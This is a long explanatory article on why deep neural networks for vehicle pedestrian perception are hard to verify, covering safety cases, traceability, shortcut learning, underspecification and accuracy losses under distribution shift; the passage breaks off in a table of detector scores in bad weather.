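# Why deep neural networks for vehicle perception are hard to verify

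## What a perception network does and what verifying it would mean

A perception network is a deep neural network that turns data from a vehicle's cameras, radar or lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) into statements about the scene, such as "pedestrian, 20 metres ahead". Carmakers use these networks in driver assistance and automated driving because they recognise objects in images far better than hand-written programs do. Nobody has yet proved that such a network will recognise every pedestrian it has to, and engineers disagree about what other evidence could replace a proof. These networks are hard to verify partly because of how they are built and partly because of what an engineer would have to state before proving anything about them.

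### From camera image to brakes

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical driving system as a chain of modules. Sensors collect raw data. A perception module detects and classifies objects and estimates their positions and speeds, a prediction module forecasts where they will go in the next few seconds, and a planning module picks a safe path. A control layer then converts the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. The perception module's output is essentially a list of objects. The planner typically works from that list rather than the image, so if a pedestrian is missing from the list, the planner treats the spot where the pedestrian stands as empty road.

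Automatic emergency braking for pedestrians is a short version of this chain. The US rule FMVSS 127 requires it on all new light vehicles, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). The deadline is September 2029, but litigation and a regulatory freeze have made it unclear whether, when and in what form the rule will take effect, as the lawyers Harris, Cheatum and Brown explain in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (2026).

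SMIRK, an open-source pedestrian braking system, is an unusually well-documented example. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents it with a complete safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its learned component is acceptably safe. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and its developers warn against using it in a real car. Its operational design domain (the conditions in which it is meant to work) is limited to very easy driving on a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, at no more than 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

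In SMIRK, a radar first detects an object ahead. A conventional program then computes the time to collision, assuming that neither the car nor the object changes speed or direction. If that time is under four seconds (about 78 metres from a stationary object at top speed), the program sends the latest camera image, 752 by 480 pixels, to the perception network. The network returns a box around anything it classifies as a pedestrian, with a confidence score. Two safeguards then check the result: an anomaly detector, itself a neural network, which flags images unlike the training data, and a set of hand-written rules, such as that pedestrians do not fly. If the detection passes, a brake manager commands full braking.

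An end-to-end design replaces most of this chain with a single network that maps sensor data straight to steering and acceleration. The idea goes back to ALVINN, a 1989 system whose small network steered a vehicle using a 30-by-32 camera image and a laser range image, as Kapse (2026) recounts in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*. Tesla adopted the approach for its consumer cars in 2024, when, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez, version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software replaced thousands of lines of rule-based code with one network. However, the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls the term "end-to-end" overloaded, because many systems described this way keep a good deal of internal structure and are end-to-end only in that their parts are trained together for the final driving behaviour.

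With a modular design, a safety assessor can compare the object list for a given image with where the pedestrian really was. A pure end-to-end network produces no such list. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017), a study of the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, adds that even if engineers found a region of the trained network that behaved like a lane detector, retraining on slightly different data could rearrange it, leaving no stable component to assess. The paper recommends that the standard not encourage end-to-end designs, but industry has since moved towards them. A stand-alone pedestrian detector is easier to verify than an end-to-end network because assessors can compare its output with the scene, but verifying it is still difficult.

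### A function with millions of fitted numbers

Mathematically, a neural network is a function that takes one list of numbers and returns another. A colour image of SMIRK's size amounts to a little over a million numbers, three for each of 360,960 pixels. The function is a sequence of layers, and each layer performs two steps, which Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023) set out in *When to Trust AI*. It forms weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers, adding a constant to each, and then applies a fixed non-linear function to every sum. A common choice is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit:

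ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

The ReLU function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without a step like this, all the layers together would compute only a weighted sum, which is too simple to tell a pedestrian from a signpost.

A toy network from *Learning to Split* (2025), a paper on verification algorithms, shows the arithmetic. It has two inputs, x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 1, and one output:

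y = −ReLU(2x₁) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

For x₁ = 0.3 and x₂ = 0.7, the first ReLU gives 0.6. The second has an input of −0.4 and gives 0. The network's output is −0.6.

Networks for recognising objects differ from this mainly in scale. A classifier ends with one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. A detector also locates the objects. SMIRK uses an off-the-shelf detector, YOLOv5s, which divides the image into a grid, computes candidate boxes and confidence scores for each cell, then discards duplicates. YOLOv5s has 191 layers and about 7.5 million parameters, which are the weights and constants in those sums.

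A training program sets the network's 7.5 million parameters. Engineers choose the arrangement of layers, collect examples labelled with the right answers, and define a loss function, which *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) describes as a positive number that measures how wrong the output is. The program runs the network on a few examples, computes the loss, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces it, and repeats. SMIRK's developers used the simulator to generate 4,928 scenarios as examples. In each, one of eight human figures crosses the road or walks along it, with speeds, angles and distances varied systematically. The developers trained the network on three of the figures, two men and a woman, and kept the other five, including the only child, for testing. After training, they set the score a box needs to count as a pedestrian at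 0.448, to keep false detections to about one per thousand images on held-back development data.

Nobody writes down what a pedestrian is during this procedure. The examples carry that information, and training pushes the network to agree with them on average. This average doesn't quite measure what a safety engineer cares about. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) at the automotive supplier Bosch point out that standard loss functions give every example equal weight, even though a mistake about a person just in front of the bumper is far more dangerous than one about a figure in the distance. Developers can correct for this with extra weights or extra examples, but they must choose to do so.

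### Tracing a requirement to code

Programmers write conventional safety software from rules, whereas in machine learning the rules emerge from data. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021), a review of 217 papers, describes the first approach as deduction and the second as induction. Because people write conventional code to meet stated requirements, assessors can demand evidence linking that code to the requirements. Under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, developers must trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, the test cases for that code and the results of those tests, as *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) explains.

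Such a link, or trace, can be as simple as a comment. Aravantinos and Diehl give the example of a function with the tag REQ_123 in the line above it. Checking traces in both directions reveals code with no requirement, which may be unnecessary or do something nobody wanted, and requirements with no code, which somebody has usually forgotten to implement.

SMIRK contains both sorts of software. The rule that the system reacts when the time to collision falls below four seconds is a comparison in the radar program, and an assessor can read that line and check the number. The network's ability to identify pedestrians is spread over 7.5 million parameters, so no line of code corresponds to that requirement. The code that runs the network is generic and would run just as well with parameters fitted to traffic cones.

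Durand and colleagues give several reasons why nobody can draw a finer trace. Different subsets of the parameters are active for different inputs, so an engineer cannot isolate the effect of any one parameter. The parameters' values come from data, not from physics or a requirement, and the quantities that the middle layers compute are hard to interpret. Aravantinos and Diehl point to a more basic cause, the kind of task people use networks for. If engineers could refine "recognise pedestrians" into instructions precise enough to program from, they could write the program and would not need a network.

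Developers can still trace some requirements on the network to requirements on the data. SMIRK's developers drew up a matrix of these links, which includes the requirement that the images show crossing pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 metres. Such links show that the developers considered a case, but not that the network handles it in general. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) identifies this limit as the main problem with tracing learned components.

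How much the loss matters is debatable. Aravantinos and Diehl themselves regard traces as a pragmatic substitute for a proper argument that the code is correct, and *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) finds that the gap does not affect software at DO-178C's low-criticality Level D, because the relevant objectives do not apply there. Durand and colleagues would treat the network as a black box and judge it by its measured performance over its whole operating domain, much as engineers qualify hardware. This position is coherent, but it relies entirely on the measurements, so anyone who takes it has to show that the test data represent real driving conditions.

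### Testing, proof, validation and approval

Engineers use "verification" for any check that a product meets its stated requirements. They usually do this by testing, which means choosing an input, running the system, and comparing the output with the requirement. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a property holds for every input in a stated set.

Suppose the toy network must never output a y above −0.5. The input tried above gave −0.6, so the test passes, but the requirement is false because x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0 give y = 0. A weaker requirement is that y is never positive. No finite number of tests can establish this, because there are infinitely many permitted inputs, but a short proof can. If x₁ is zero or negative, both ReLU terms are zero because x₂ is never negative, so y is 0. If x₁ is positive, the first term subtracts 2x₁ and the second adds at most x₁, so y is negative.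 Kwiatkowska and Zhang give the general form of these requirements: for all inputs that satisfy a precondition, the output satisfies a postcondition. Programs can search for proofs of such requirements, but for networks with millions of parameters the search takes a very large amount of computation.

Tests of a real detector sample a far larger space. SMIRK's testers divided the pedestrian's starting position, distance, appearance, speed and direction, and the car's speed, into ranges, which gave 2,430 combinations. They ran 25 scenarios, chosen so that every pair of ranges would occur together. Each combination covers an enormous number of distinct images. If every colour value can take 256 levels, the number of possible images at SMIRK's resolution has about 2.6 million digits. Nearly all of these images are noise, but those that show a person on a road are still far too many to test.

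Validation concerns a different matter, whether the requirement itself is the right one. SMIRK's requirements cover upright pedestrians only; its developers did not design it for people sitting or lying on the road. A flawless proof that it meets those requirements would do nothing for someone who has fallen in front of the car. (Machine-learning engineers also speak of a "validation set", by which they mean held-back examples for tuning a network, and this has little to do with validation in the safety engineer's sense.)

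Approval is a legal act. In the European Union, an authority must check a vehicle type against the applicable standards before the manufacturer may sell it, whereas in the United States manufacturers declare compliance themselves, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Comparative Overview EU-US Vehicle Standards*. The US road-safety agency, NHTSA, issues no type approvals and certifies no vehicles, according to its *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026). Safety standards, some of them written for machine learning, inform these decisions but do not replace them.

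In law and safety engineering, "certified" means formally assured to conform to requirements. Tambon and colleagues define certification as written assurance from a third party, though under the US system the manufacturer gives it. In research on neural networks, "certified" means that somebody has computed a mathematical guarantee, often about a single input. The "certified robustness" in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025), for example, is the guarantee that a small change to an input would not have changed the network's output. Even thousands of certified outputs in this sense do not give a network permission to control a brake, and a manufacturer's certification label on a car does not mean that anyone has proved anything about the network inside it.

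### The assessor's question

An assessor of SMIRK's detector must weigh two dangers. The network may miss a pedestrian, or the car may brake hard for something that isn't a pedestrian, which the developers call ghost braking. Borg and colleagues rate a missed pedestrian as more severe, with a high risk of death, but note that the driver can still brake. Ghost braking can also kill, and the driver has no chance to intervene. Lowering the detector's cut-off score from 0.448 would catch more pedestrians but also produce more false detections.

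The developers turned these dangers into numerical targets. The network may miss at most 7 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres, and it may produce at most one false detection per thousand images within 80 metres. The 7 per cent limit applies to single images, and the camera delivers ten a second, so a pedestrian missed in one image may be detected in the next. But consecutive images look much alike, so misses can come in runs. A further target therefore requires that in 99 per cent of five-image sequences, the network misses a pedestrian within 80 metres in no more than one image.

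An error in the network's output does not always create danger on the road. Abrecht and colleagues describe a chain in which some condition in the scene triggers a weakness in the network, the output is wrong, and the vehicle may then behave dangerously. For example, confusing an unfamiliar stop sign with another sign that also requires stopping is harmless. In SMIRK's tests, a box counts as a false detection if it overlaps the true outline of a pedestrian too little, even though braking for it would be right.

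The assessor therefore has a set of targets, a network with no line of code to inspect, and test results from scenes the developers chose. The assessor must decide what evidence would justify relying on this detector for the pedestrians it will have to detect in use, most of whom will not look like anyone in the training data.

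## The argument that learned correlations leave unfamiliar inputs undetermined

Engineers call the range and mix of situations behind the training data the training distribution. An input from outside it, such as a pedestrian or a street unlike any in the training images, is an unfamiliar input (the research literature says "out-of-distribution"). The usual argument against trusting perception networks on such inputs is that training settles what a network does with familiar images and leaves the rest open. It has five premises:

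1. Training rewards any feature that helps to predict the label, whether or not the feature has anything to do with the task.
2. Many different functions therefore fit the training data equally well.
3. These functions give different answers on unfamiliar inputs.
4. Held-out test images from the same source as the training images cannot reveal which of the functions training has produced.
5. The road keeps supplying unfamiliar inputs.

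If all five hold, good test results on familiar data do not justify trusting the network on unfamiliar inputs.

### Two features and one equation

A detector with only two inputs shows how the premises fit together. Let s be 1 if the image contains a human shape and 0 if it doesn't. Let c measure the stripes of a zebra crossing, with the value 3 for a crossing and 0 for none. The detector computes

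score = w₁·s + w₂·c

and reports a pedestrian if the score is at least 0.5. Suppose that every pedestrian in the training data is on a crossing, so that s = 1 and c = 3, with a target score of 1. The other training images show empty road without a crossing. Their target is 0, and they score 0 whatever the weights are. A pair of weights then fits all the data perfectly if

w₁ + 3w₂ = 1

This is one equation with two unknowns, so infinitely many pairs satisfy it. Three of them behave as follows:

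| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Person on a crossing | Person away from a crossing | Empty crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0.1, 0.3) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| (0, ⅓) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Training by gradient descent leads to one particular pair of weights. With squared error, the loss for a pedestrian image is (w₁ + 3w₂ − 1)². Because c is three times as large as s, every step changes w₂ three times as much as w₁. If both weights start at zero, w₂ is always three times w₁, and the only such pair that brings the loss to zero is (0.1, 0.3). The trained detector gives a person away from a crossing a score of 0.1, so it misses them. It gives an empty crossing 0.9, so the car brakes when no one is there. Testing on held-out images from the same streets would not reveal either fault, because all three detectors in the table would classify every image correctly.

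The pair (0.1, 0.3) has the smallest sum of squares of all the pairs that fit. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) mathematically analyses a simple type of neural network with fixed random weights in its first layer, where gradient descent from zero also finds the solution with the smallest sum of squares. If the detector's training starts from (0.9, 0) instead, gradient descent ends at (0.91, 0.03), and the detector finds the person away from the crossing with a score of 0.91. Nothing in the training data or the test results distinguishes this detector from the dangerous one.

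One training image of a person away from a crossing would remove the ambiguity in the example, because it forces w₁ to be 1 and w₂ to be 0. This is easy because the example has only two features and both are named. Nobody has a list of the features that a network could use in camera images.

### Shortcuts

The zebra crossing in the example is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what the network is meant to learn. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe shortcuts as decision rules that work on test data from the training distribution but fail under other conditions. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fitted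 the data: shape, location and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network learned to use location. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its performance fell to the level of random guessing when location no longer predicted the shape.

Geirhos and colleagues add that a convolutional network, the standard type for images, could not have taken this shortcut, because of its architecture. Designers can therefore rule out some functions that fit the data, though convolutional networks take other shortcuts. They tend to classify by texture, so they label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. Some fail to recognise cows on a beach because they relied on the grass in the training photographs. One network seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but did much worse on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital,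 partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

*Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and explains that training rewards shortcuts because its only objective is to reduce error. It adds that networks rely more on simple features than on complex ones, even when the complex ones are more informative. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) treats shortcuts as partly a product of training history, in which a cue that is reliable early in training can shape later decisions.

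*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that there is still no agreed formal definition of a shortcut, although the competing definitions agree that shortcuts are easy to learn and do not generalise. An assessor therefore cannot check a safety requirement such as "the network uses no shortcuts" until someone specifies which features count as shortcuts.

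### Fifty networks with the same test score

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many networks that perform about equally well on held-out data. In their example from epidemiology, one can estimate from case numbers early in an epidemic how fast infections are growing, but many combinations of transmission rate and infectious period produce the same growth. Models with different combinations fit the early data identically, yet their predictions of the peak can differ by orders of magnitude.

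To look for the same effect in vision, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the initial weights and other chance elements of training. They performed almost identically on the standard test, with an average accuracy of 75.9 per cent and a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, and a copy's accuracy on the standard test barely predicted its accuracy on these images. On average, two copies gave different answers for about 16 per cent of the standard images, but for about 51 per cent of the images in ObjectNet, a collection that shows everyday objects in varied settings and positions.

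The experiment, which used an ordinary training procedure, supports the premise that functions with the same test score can differ on unfamiliar inputs. The size of the effect depended heavily on the type of change to the images. Altering their brightness produced a standard deviation of only 0.3 points. A larger network and more data reduced the variation under some changes but did not eliminate it. Thirty copies of a larger classifier, pretrained on 300 million images and then trained on ImageNet, varied less than copies of the smaller one under pixelation (0.8 points) but more under changes of contrast (1.9 points).

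### Confidence far from the training data

Undetermined answers would be less dangerous if the network always had low confidence in them. A classifier usually turns its scores f₁, f₂ and so on into confidences with the softmax formula:

confidence in class k = exp(f_k) / (exp(f₁) + exp(f₂) + …)

A classifier's confidence depends only on the differences between the scores it gives each class. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, for networks built from ReLUs, this confidence approaches 100 per cent as the input moves away from the training data in almost any direction.

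The proof relies on the fact that the network computes weighted sums plus constants as long as no ReLU switches between zero and non-zero output. The switching points divide the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides. An input moving outwards from the origin in a straight line crosses some of these boundaries, then enters a region it never leaves. From there on, each class score changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes have exactly the same weights in that region, which Hein and colleagues consider hardly imaginable in a normally trained network, the gap between one score and the others grows steadily in its favour.

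Suppose that in this outer region the scores for "pedestrian" and "background" start equal, and that the first rises by 2 per unit of distance and the second by 1. After one unit the gap is 1, and the confidence in "pedestrian" is 73 per cent. It reaches 99.3 per cent after five units and exceeds 99.99 per cent after ten, although the input has become less like anything in the training data. Radial basis function networks compute their scores from the distance to stored examples, and far from the data they give every class about the same confidence. The overconfidence therefore comes from the ReLU design, not from learning from examples as such.

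The theorem concerns inputs that can be arbitrarily far from the training data. Pixel values lie between fixed limits, so no image can be. Hein and colleagues say that the theorem does not directly apply to images, though they did construct noise images to which ordinary networks gave high confidence. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020), an analysis by engineers at Bosch, cites the result as a concern for driving. The concern is reasonable, but for camera images the evidence comes from experiments rather than from the theorem.

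Later experiments provide partial evidence against this argument. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on eight datasets and found that outputs often drifted towards a constant as inputs became less familiar. This constant was close to the best single answer possible without looking at the input. In the networks they examined, unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the output depended mostly on the fixed constants in the networks' sums. They also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to cause an error.

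For a classifier with many equally common classes, the drift means low confidence in all of them, which is a sensible response. A pedestrian detector may respond less safely, because most places in most images contain no pedestrian and the best blind guess is therefore that nobody is there. If detectors follow the same pattern, which Kang and colleagues did not test, they would tend to miss unfamiliar pedestrians. Consistent with this, *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) reports that five current detectors mostly missed objects, rather than mislabelling them, when the background behind the objects was changed.

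### Orange shirts and overgrown stop signs

Critics of self-driving technology have made versions of this argument that differ greatly in strength. Philip Koopman, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who works with the car industry, gave a careful one in IEEE Spectrum's *Why AI Makes It Hard to Prove That Self-Driving Cars Are Safe*. If the people around a test car all wear orange safety shirts, the network may learn to recognise either arms and legs or orange shirts. If the developers collect their data in summer, the network may fail to recognise people in hats. Koopman argues that nobody knows which features the network has learned. He proposes the modest remedy of requiring manufacturers to explain to an independent agency why their training and test data represent the conditions in which the car will drive.

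Missy Cummings, then director of Duke University's Humans and Autonomy Laboratory, went further in Wood's interview *Self-driving cars might never be able to drive themselves*. She said that a network trained on a million images of stop signs cannot recognise a sign that does not match those images exactly, and that a strand of kudzu, a climbing plant, across the top fifth of the sign would make it fail. The remark drew criticism in October 2021, when Cummings was about to become a safety adviser to NHTSA. A Tesla supporter writing for EV Obsession quoted a Twitter user's objection that the whole point of training is to recognise things that aren't perfect matches. On this view, the network would pick out the red octagon and white letters and ignore the leaves as noise.

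Cummings's claim is false if taken literally, because networks correctly classify most held-out test images, none of which exactly match the training images. Engineers also train networks on partly hidden signs. *Training A Neural Network For Partially Occluded Road Sign Identification* (2025) reviews several such systems, one of which found 79 per cent of the signs in a mixture of visible and partly hidden ones. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats hidden signs as routine and grades how much of each is covered, in steps of 25 per cent. But the critics were also too confident when they wrote that a network would ignore the leaves even if it had never been trained on such an obstruction. The training data don't determine how the network would respond, so the claim needed a test with a real sign and leaves.

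*Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021) develops the argument further. Networks build patterns up from pixels, whereas people also reason from the top down, using their expectations to fill in the hidden part of a sign. Engineers usually respond to a failure by collecting more examples of it. Cummings accepts this as one answer but doubts that it is practical, because every new sensor or condition requires more data.

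The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus emphasizes how varied road conditions are. In *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven't Earned Their Stripes*, he argues that unusual circumstances, known as edge cases, often confound machine learning, and that complicated domains have more of them. Developers largely agree that road conditions are varied. Ed Olson, chief executive of the self-driving company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew (2026) the example of someone walking down the street with a disco ball. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) acknowledges that recent incidents have exposed the limits of automated vehicles in unusual situations. The premise that vehicles will keep encountering unfamiliar inputs is the least disputed of the five.

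### Interpolation and extrapolation

Many people reduce the argument to the slogan that networks can interpolate between their training examples but not extrapolate beyond them. In *Limitations of Deep Neural Networks*, a discussion of Marcus's *Deep Learning* (2018), Tsimenidis (2020) says that networks "can not extrapolate at all". Whether this is true depends on what extrapolation means.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, use a geometric definition. A new image is an interpolation if it lies in the convex hull of the training images, which means that someone could produce it by averaging training images with suitable weights. Otherwise it is an extrapolation. For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, a theorem states that for large d, a new point almost never falls inside the hull unless the number of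 examples exceeds roughly

2^(d/2) / d

For 100 dimensions this is about 11 trillion examples, and images have far more dimensions. The result also holds when images are represented by a trained network's internal values instead of raw pixels. Using 30 of the 512 values the network computes for each image, only about 1 per cent of ImageNet's test images lay inside the hull. By this definition networks extrapolate almost all the time, and they often do it well. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that extrapolation does not indicate how well a network will generalise.

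This refutes the slogan, but the five premises concern the distribution of the data, not convex hulls. A test image can lie outside the hull of the training images and still come from the same distribution. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes a reply to Balestriero and colleagues, which it attributes to the AI researcher François Chollet. On this account, realistic images occupy a thin, curved surface within the space of all possible images, and the relevant test is whether a new image lies between familiar ones along that surface. The paper says both accounts are probably right and predicts that networks will extrapolate poorly beyond the surface.

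The geometric definition can also err in the opposite direction. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives the example of a system trained on data from dry days and wet days. A damp road lies between the two, so it may well count as an interpolation. Yet no training example shows what to do on a damp road, and the system might treat it as entirely dry or entirely wet.

Mathematicians can prove that some kinds of extrapolation work. *Into the danger zone* (2026) gives such a proof for functions with very many inputs, but only for those in a precisely defined class. Engineers have no comparable description of the function that maps images to the pedestrians in them.

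### People also use correlations

Every finite set of examples is compatible with many rules, so the first three premises apply to any learner, including a human one. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of rats that found their way through a maze by smelling the paint, although they seemed to be telling subtle colours apart. The rats lost this ability once the experimenters controlled for odour. Students who memorise a chapter can do well in a multiple-choice exam without understanding the material. Human vision also uses context, and people react faster to objects in expected surroundings.

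Human drivers rely on correlations too, so relying on them cannot by itself disqualify a network. But this does not make the network trustworthy, because we trust human drivers on other grounds. Geirhos and colleagues report that people's judgements suffer much less than networks' when the usual context is missing. A driving examiner does not need to test whether a candidate can recognise pedestrians away from crossings, because long experience shows that people with normal sight can. We have no such experience with a newly trained network, and the 50 copies of ResNet-50 show that even experience with one network may not carry over to another built the same way.

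### Training for causes

Willers and colleagues contrast networks, which learn "simply correlations", with people, who also learn causal relationships. This suggests training networks to favour features that have a stable connection with the label. Researchers collect data in several environments, such as different cities or hospitals, and look for features that predict the label the same way in all of them. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) proposes a related design for estimating an aircraft's position on a runway. The design's internal variables are meant to correspond to separate, meaningful quantities, such as the aircraft's sideways offset and its rotation, and to be unaffected by the time of day.

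The effectiveness of methods that look for stable features depends on why the network relies on the wrong feature. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish two causes. The first is that the feature improves the network's test score. In one study of skin cancer, doctors had drawn ink marks around suspicious lesions before the photographs were taken. The marks carried information from the doctors' examinations, so a network that ignored them would have scored worse. Ordinary training therefore favors networks that use the ink, and a method that looks for stable features can counteract this.

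The zebra-crossing detector has a different problem. The human shape alone would give perfect results, but the data contain no case in which the shape or the crossing appears without the other. Data from ten cities would not help if all the pedestrians in them were on crossings, because each city would contribute the same equation, w₁ + 3w₂ = 1. A causal method has no basis for choosing the shape unless an engineer supplies an assumption that favors it or images of people away from crossings. With enough such images, ordinary training would find the right weights too.

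Some combinations of features will always be missing from the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020), which presents a method for training across environments, notes that environments can differ in very many attributes, so generalising to a new one requires extrapolation. Valentin suggests withholding some combinations of features from training and testing the network on them. Success would be evidence that the network can combine features it has encountered separately, but would provide no evidence about features the engineers never thought to vary.

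### Looking inside the network

In the two-feature detector, anyone can read the weights 0.1 and 0.3 and see that the crossing counts for too much. Interpretability research tries to make real networks readable in the same way. If it succeeded, an assessor could find out which function training had produced without waiting to see how the network handled an unfamiliar input.

Researchers have had some success detecting shortcuts that they planted themselves. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes two networks trained on chest X-rays that were nearly identical, except that in one set artificial marks accompanied every case of the disease. Small classifiers attached to the intermediate layers measured how confident each network was at each stage, and the pattern of confidence revealed the shortcut. But the experimenters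 knew what they had planted and could compare the network with one trained without the marks, and the assessor of a pedestrian detector has neither advantage.

*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that shortcuts in vision networks were spread over all the layers, so there is no single place to look for them. Early layers contributed mostly by encoding the misleading feature and deep layers by losing the proper one, in proportions that varied with the data and the type of network. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) adds that networks may use features that people cannot notice. It also warns that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the output, can fail basic sanity checks or change when the image changes slightly.

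Even a convincing explanation needs to be checked against the network's behaviour. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) tests whether methods that train networks to have sensible-looking explanations also stop them using shortcuts. The experimenters add a coloured square, background or colour cast that matches the label in many of the training images, then assign the same cue at random and measure what the network does. Interpretability methods can give an assessor a good reason to reject a detector by exposing a shortcut. Finding no shortcut is much weaker evidence for accepting the detector, because the methods may have missed one.

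### Unguaranteed behaviour and bad behaviour

The argument shows that some functions fit the training data and fail on unfamiliar inputs, but not that training produces one of them. Neither the detector with weights (0.91, 0.03) nor the one with (0.1, 0.3) has a guarantee on unfamiliar inputs, yet the first still finds the person away from the crossing. A real network's behaviour depends on its design, its starting weights and the order in which it learns, as well as on the data. These influences may favour good functions or bad ones, and finding out which requires evidence about how the network actually behaves.

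Some critics have used the missing guarantee to predict commercial failure. In the 2021 interview, Cummings said the problem was unsolvable with the current approach and that no self-driving business would be viable anywhere until the industry addressed it. By August 2026, Waymo had driven more than 200 million miles without a driver, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo's cars still depend on learned perception, so this record is strong evidence against that prediction.

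The mileage counts less against the argument itself. Waymo's vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios that safe deployment at scale takes more than better AI. Waymo (2026) also describes combining several kinds of sensor and using slower vision-language models, which interpret images using general knowledge, for situations far outside the standard training data. The mileage is evidence about that whole system on the roads where it operates, and does not show that a single camera network in another car is safe.

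SMIRK's developers tested it on human figures they had held back from training, which provides evidence about how it handles unfamiliar bodies. But the same simulator generated all the images, so any feature of its roads, light or rendering that happens to accompany pedestrians in the training data also accompanies them in the test data. A detector that relied on such a feature could pass all of these tests.

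## Testing the argument: how perception networks behave on unfamiliar inputs

Researchers can test the argument by training a network on images from one source and measuring its accuracy on images from another. SMIRK's developers generated all their images with one simulator, but other researchers have run this kind of test with photographs of real roads. Their networks usually lose accuracy, with losses ranging from almost nothing to more than half. Suitable training data can remove much of this loss.

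### German networks and foreign signs

Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan of the West University of Timișoara trained small networks to sort German road signs into 43 classes. The networks are now test problems in an annual contest between verification programs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports their accuracy. The most accurate network labelled 96.45 per cent of the German test signs correctly, but only 88.17 per cent of Belgian signs and 81.50 per cent of Chinese ones, which means its error rate was more than three times as high on the Belgian signs and about five times as high on the Chinese ones.

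Eraşcu and Postovan counted only classes that also exist in the German data, which left 23 of the 62 Belgian classes and 15 of the 58 Chinese ones. The lower scores on these signs therefore can't be explained by classes missing from the training data. They may be due to differences in sign design, camera or surroundings, but these effects can't be separated using the scores alone. Part of the gap may also come from the choice of classes, since the German score covers all 43 and the shared ones could be harder than the rest. The networks are also very small, with most weights restricted to +1 or −1 to save memory and energy, and a larger network's score might drop less.

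### Detectors in fog, rain, snow and darkness

A pedestrian detector has to find people as well as label them. For *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), Mahin, Das and colleagues trained five detectors on 12,424 photographs of clear daytime driving from the BDD100K dataset. They then tested the detectors on 3,563 other clear-day images and on about 3,100 images of fog, rain, snow and night from the ACDC dataset.

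They measured average precision, which is the share of boxes that are correct, averaged over all the levels of detection that different cut-off scores can produce. A perfect detector scores 100 per cent. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true outline is at least half of the area that the two cover together. The scores for people, in per cent, were:

| Detector | Clear day | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
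|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n (small) | 53.2 | 46.3 | 38.8 | 48.4 | 31.1 |
| YOLOv8m (medium) | 62.7 | 56.1 | 47.6 | 55.9 | 40.6 |
| YOLO11m (medium) | 63.9 | 57.3 | 48.8 | 57.5 | 41.8 |
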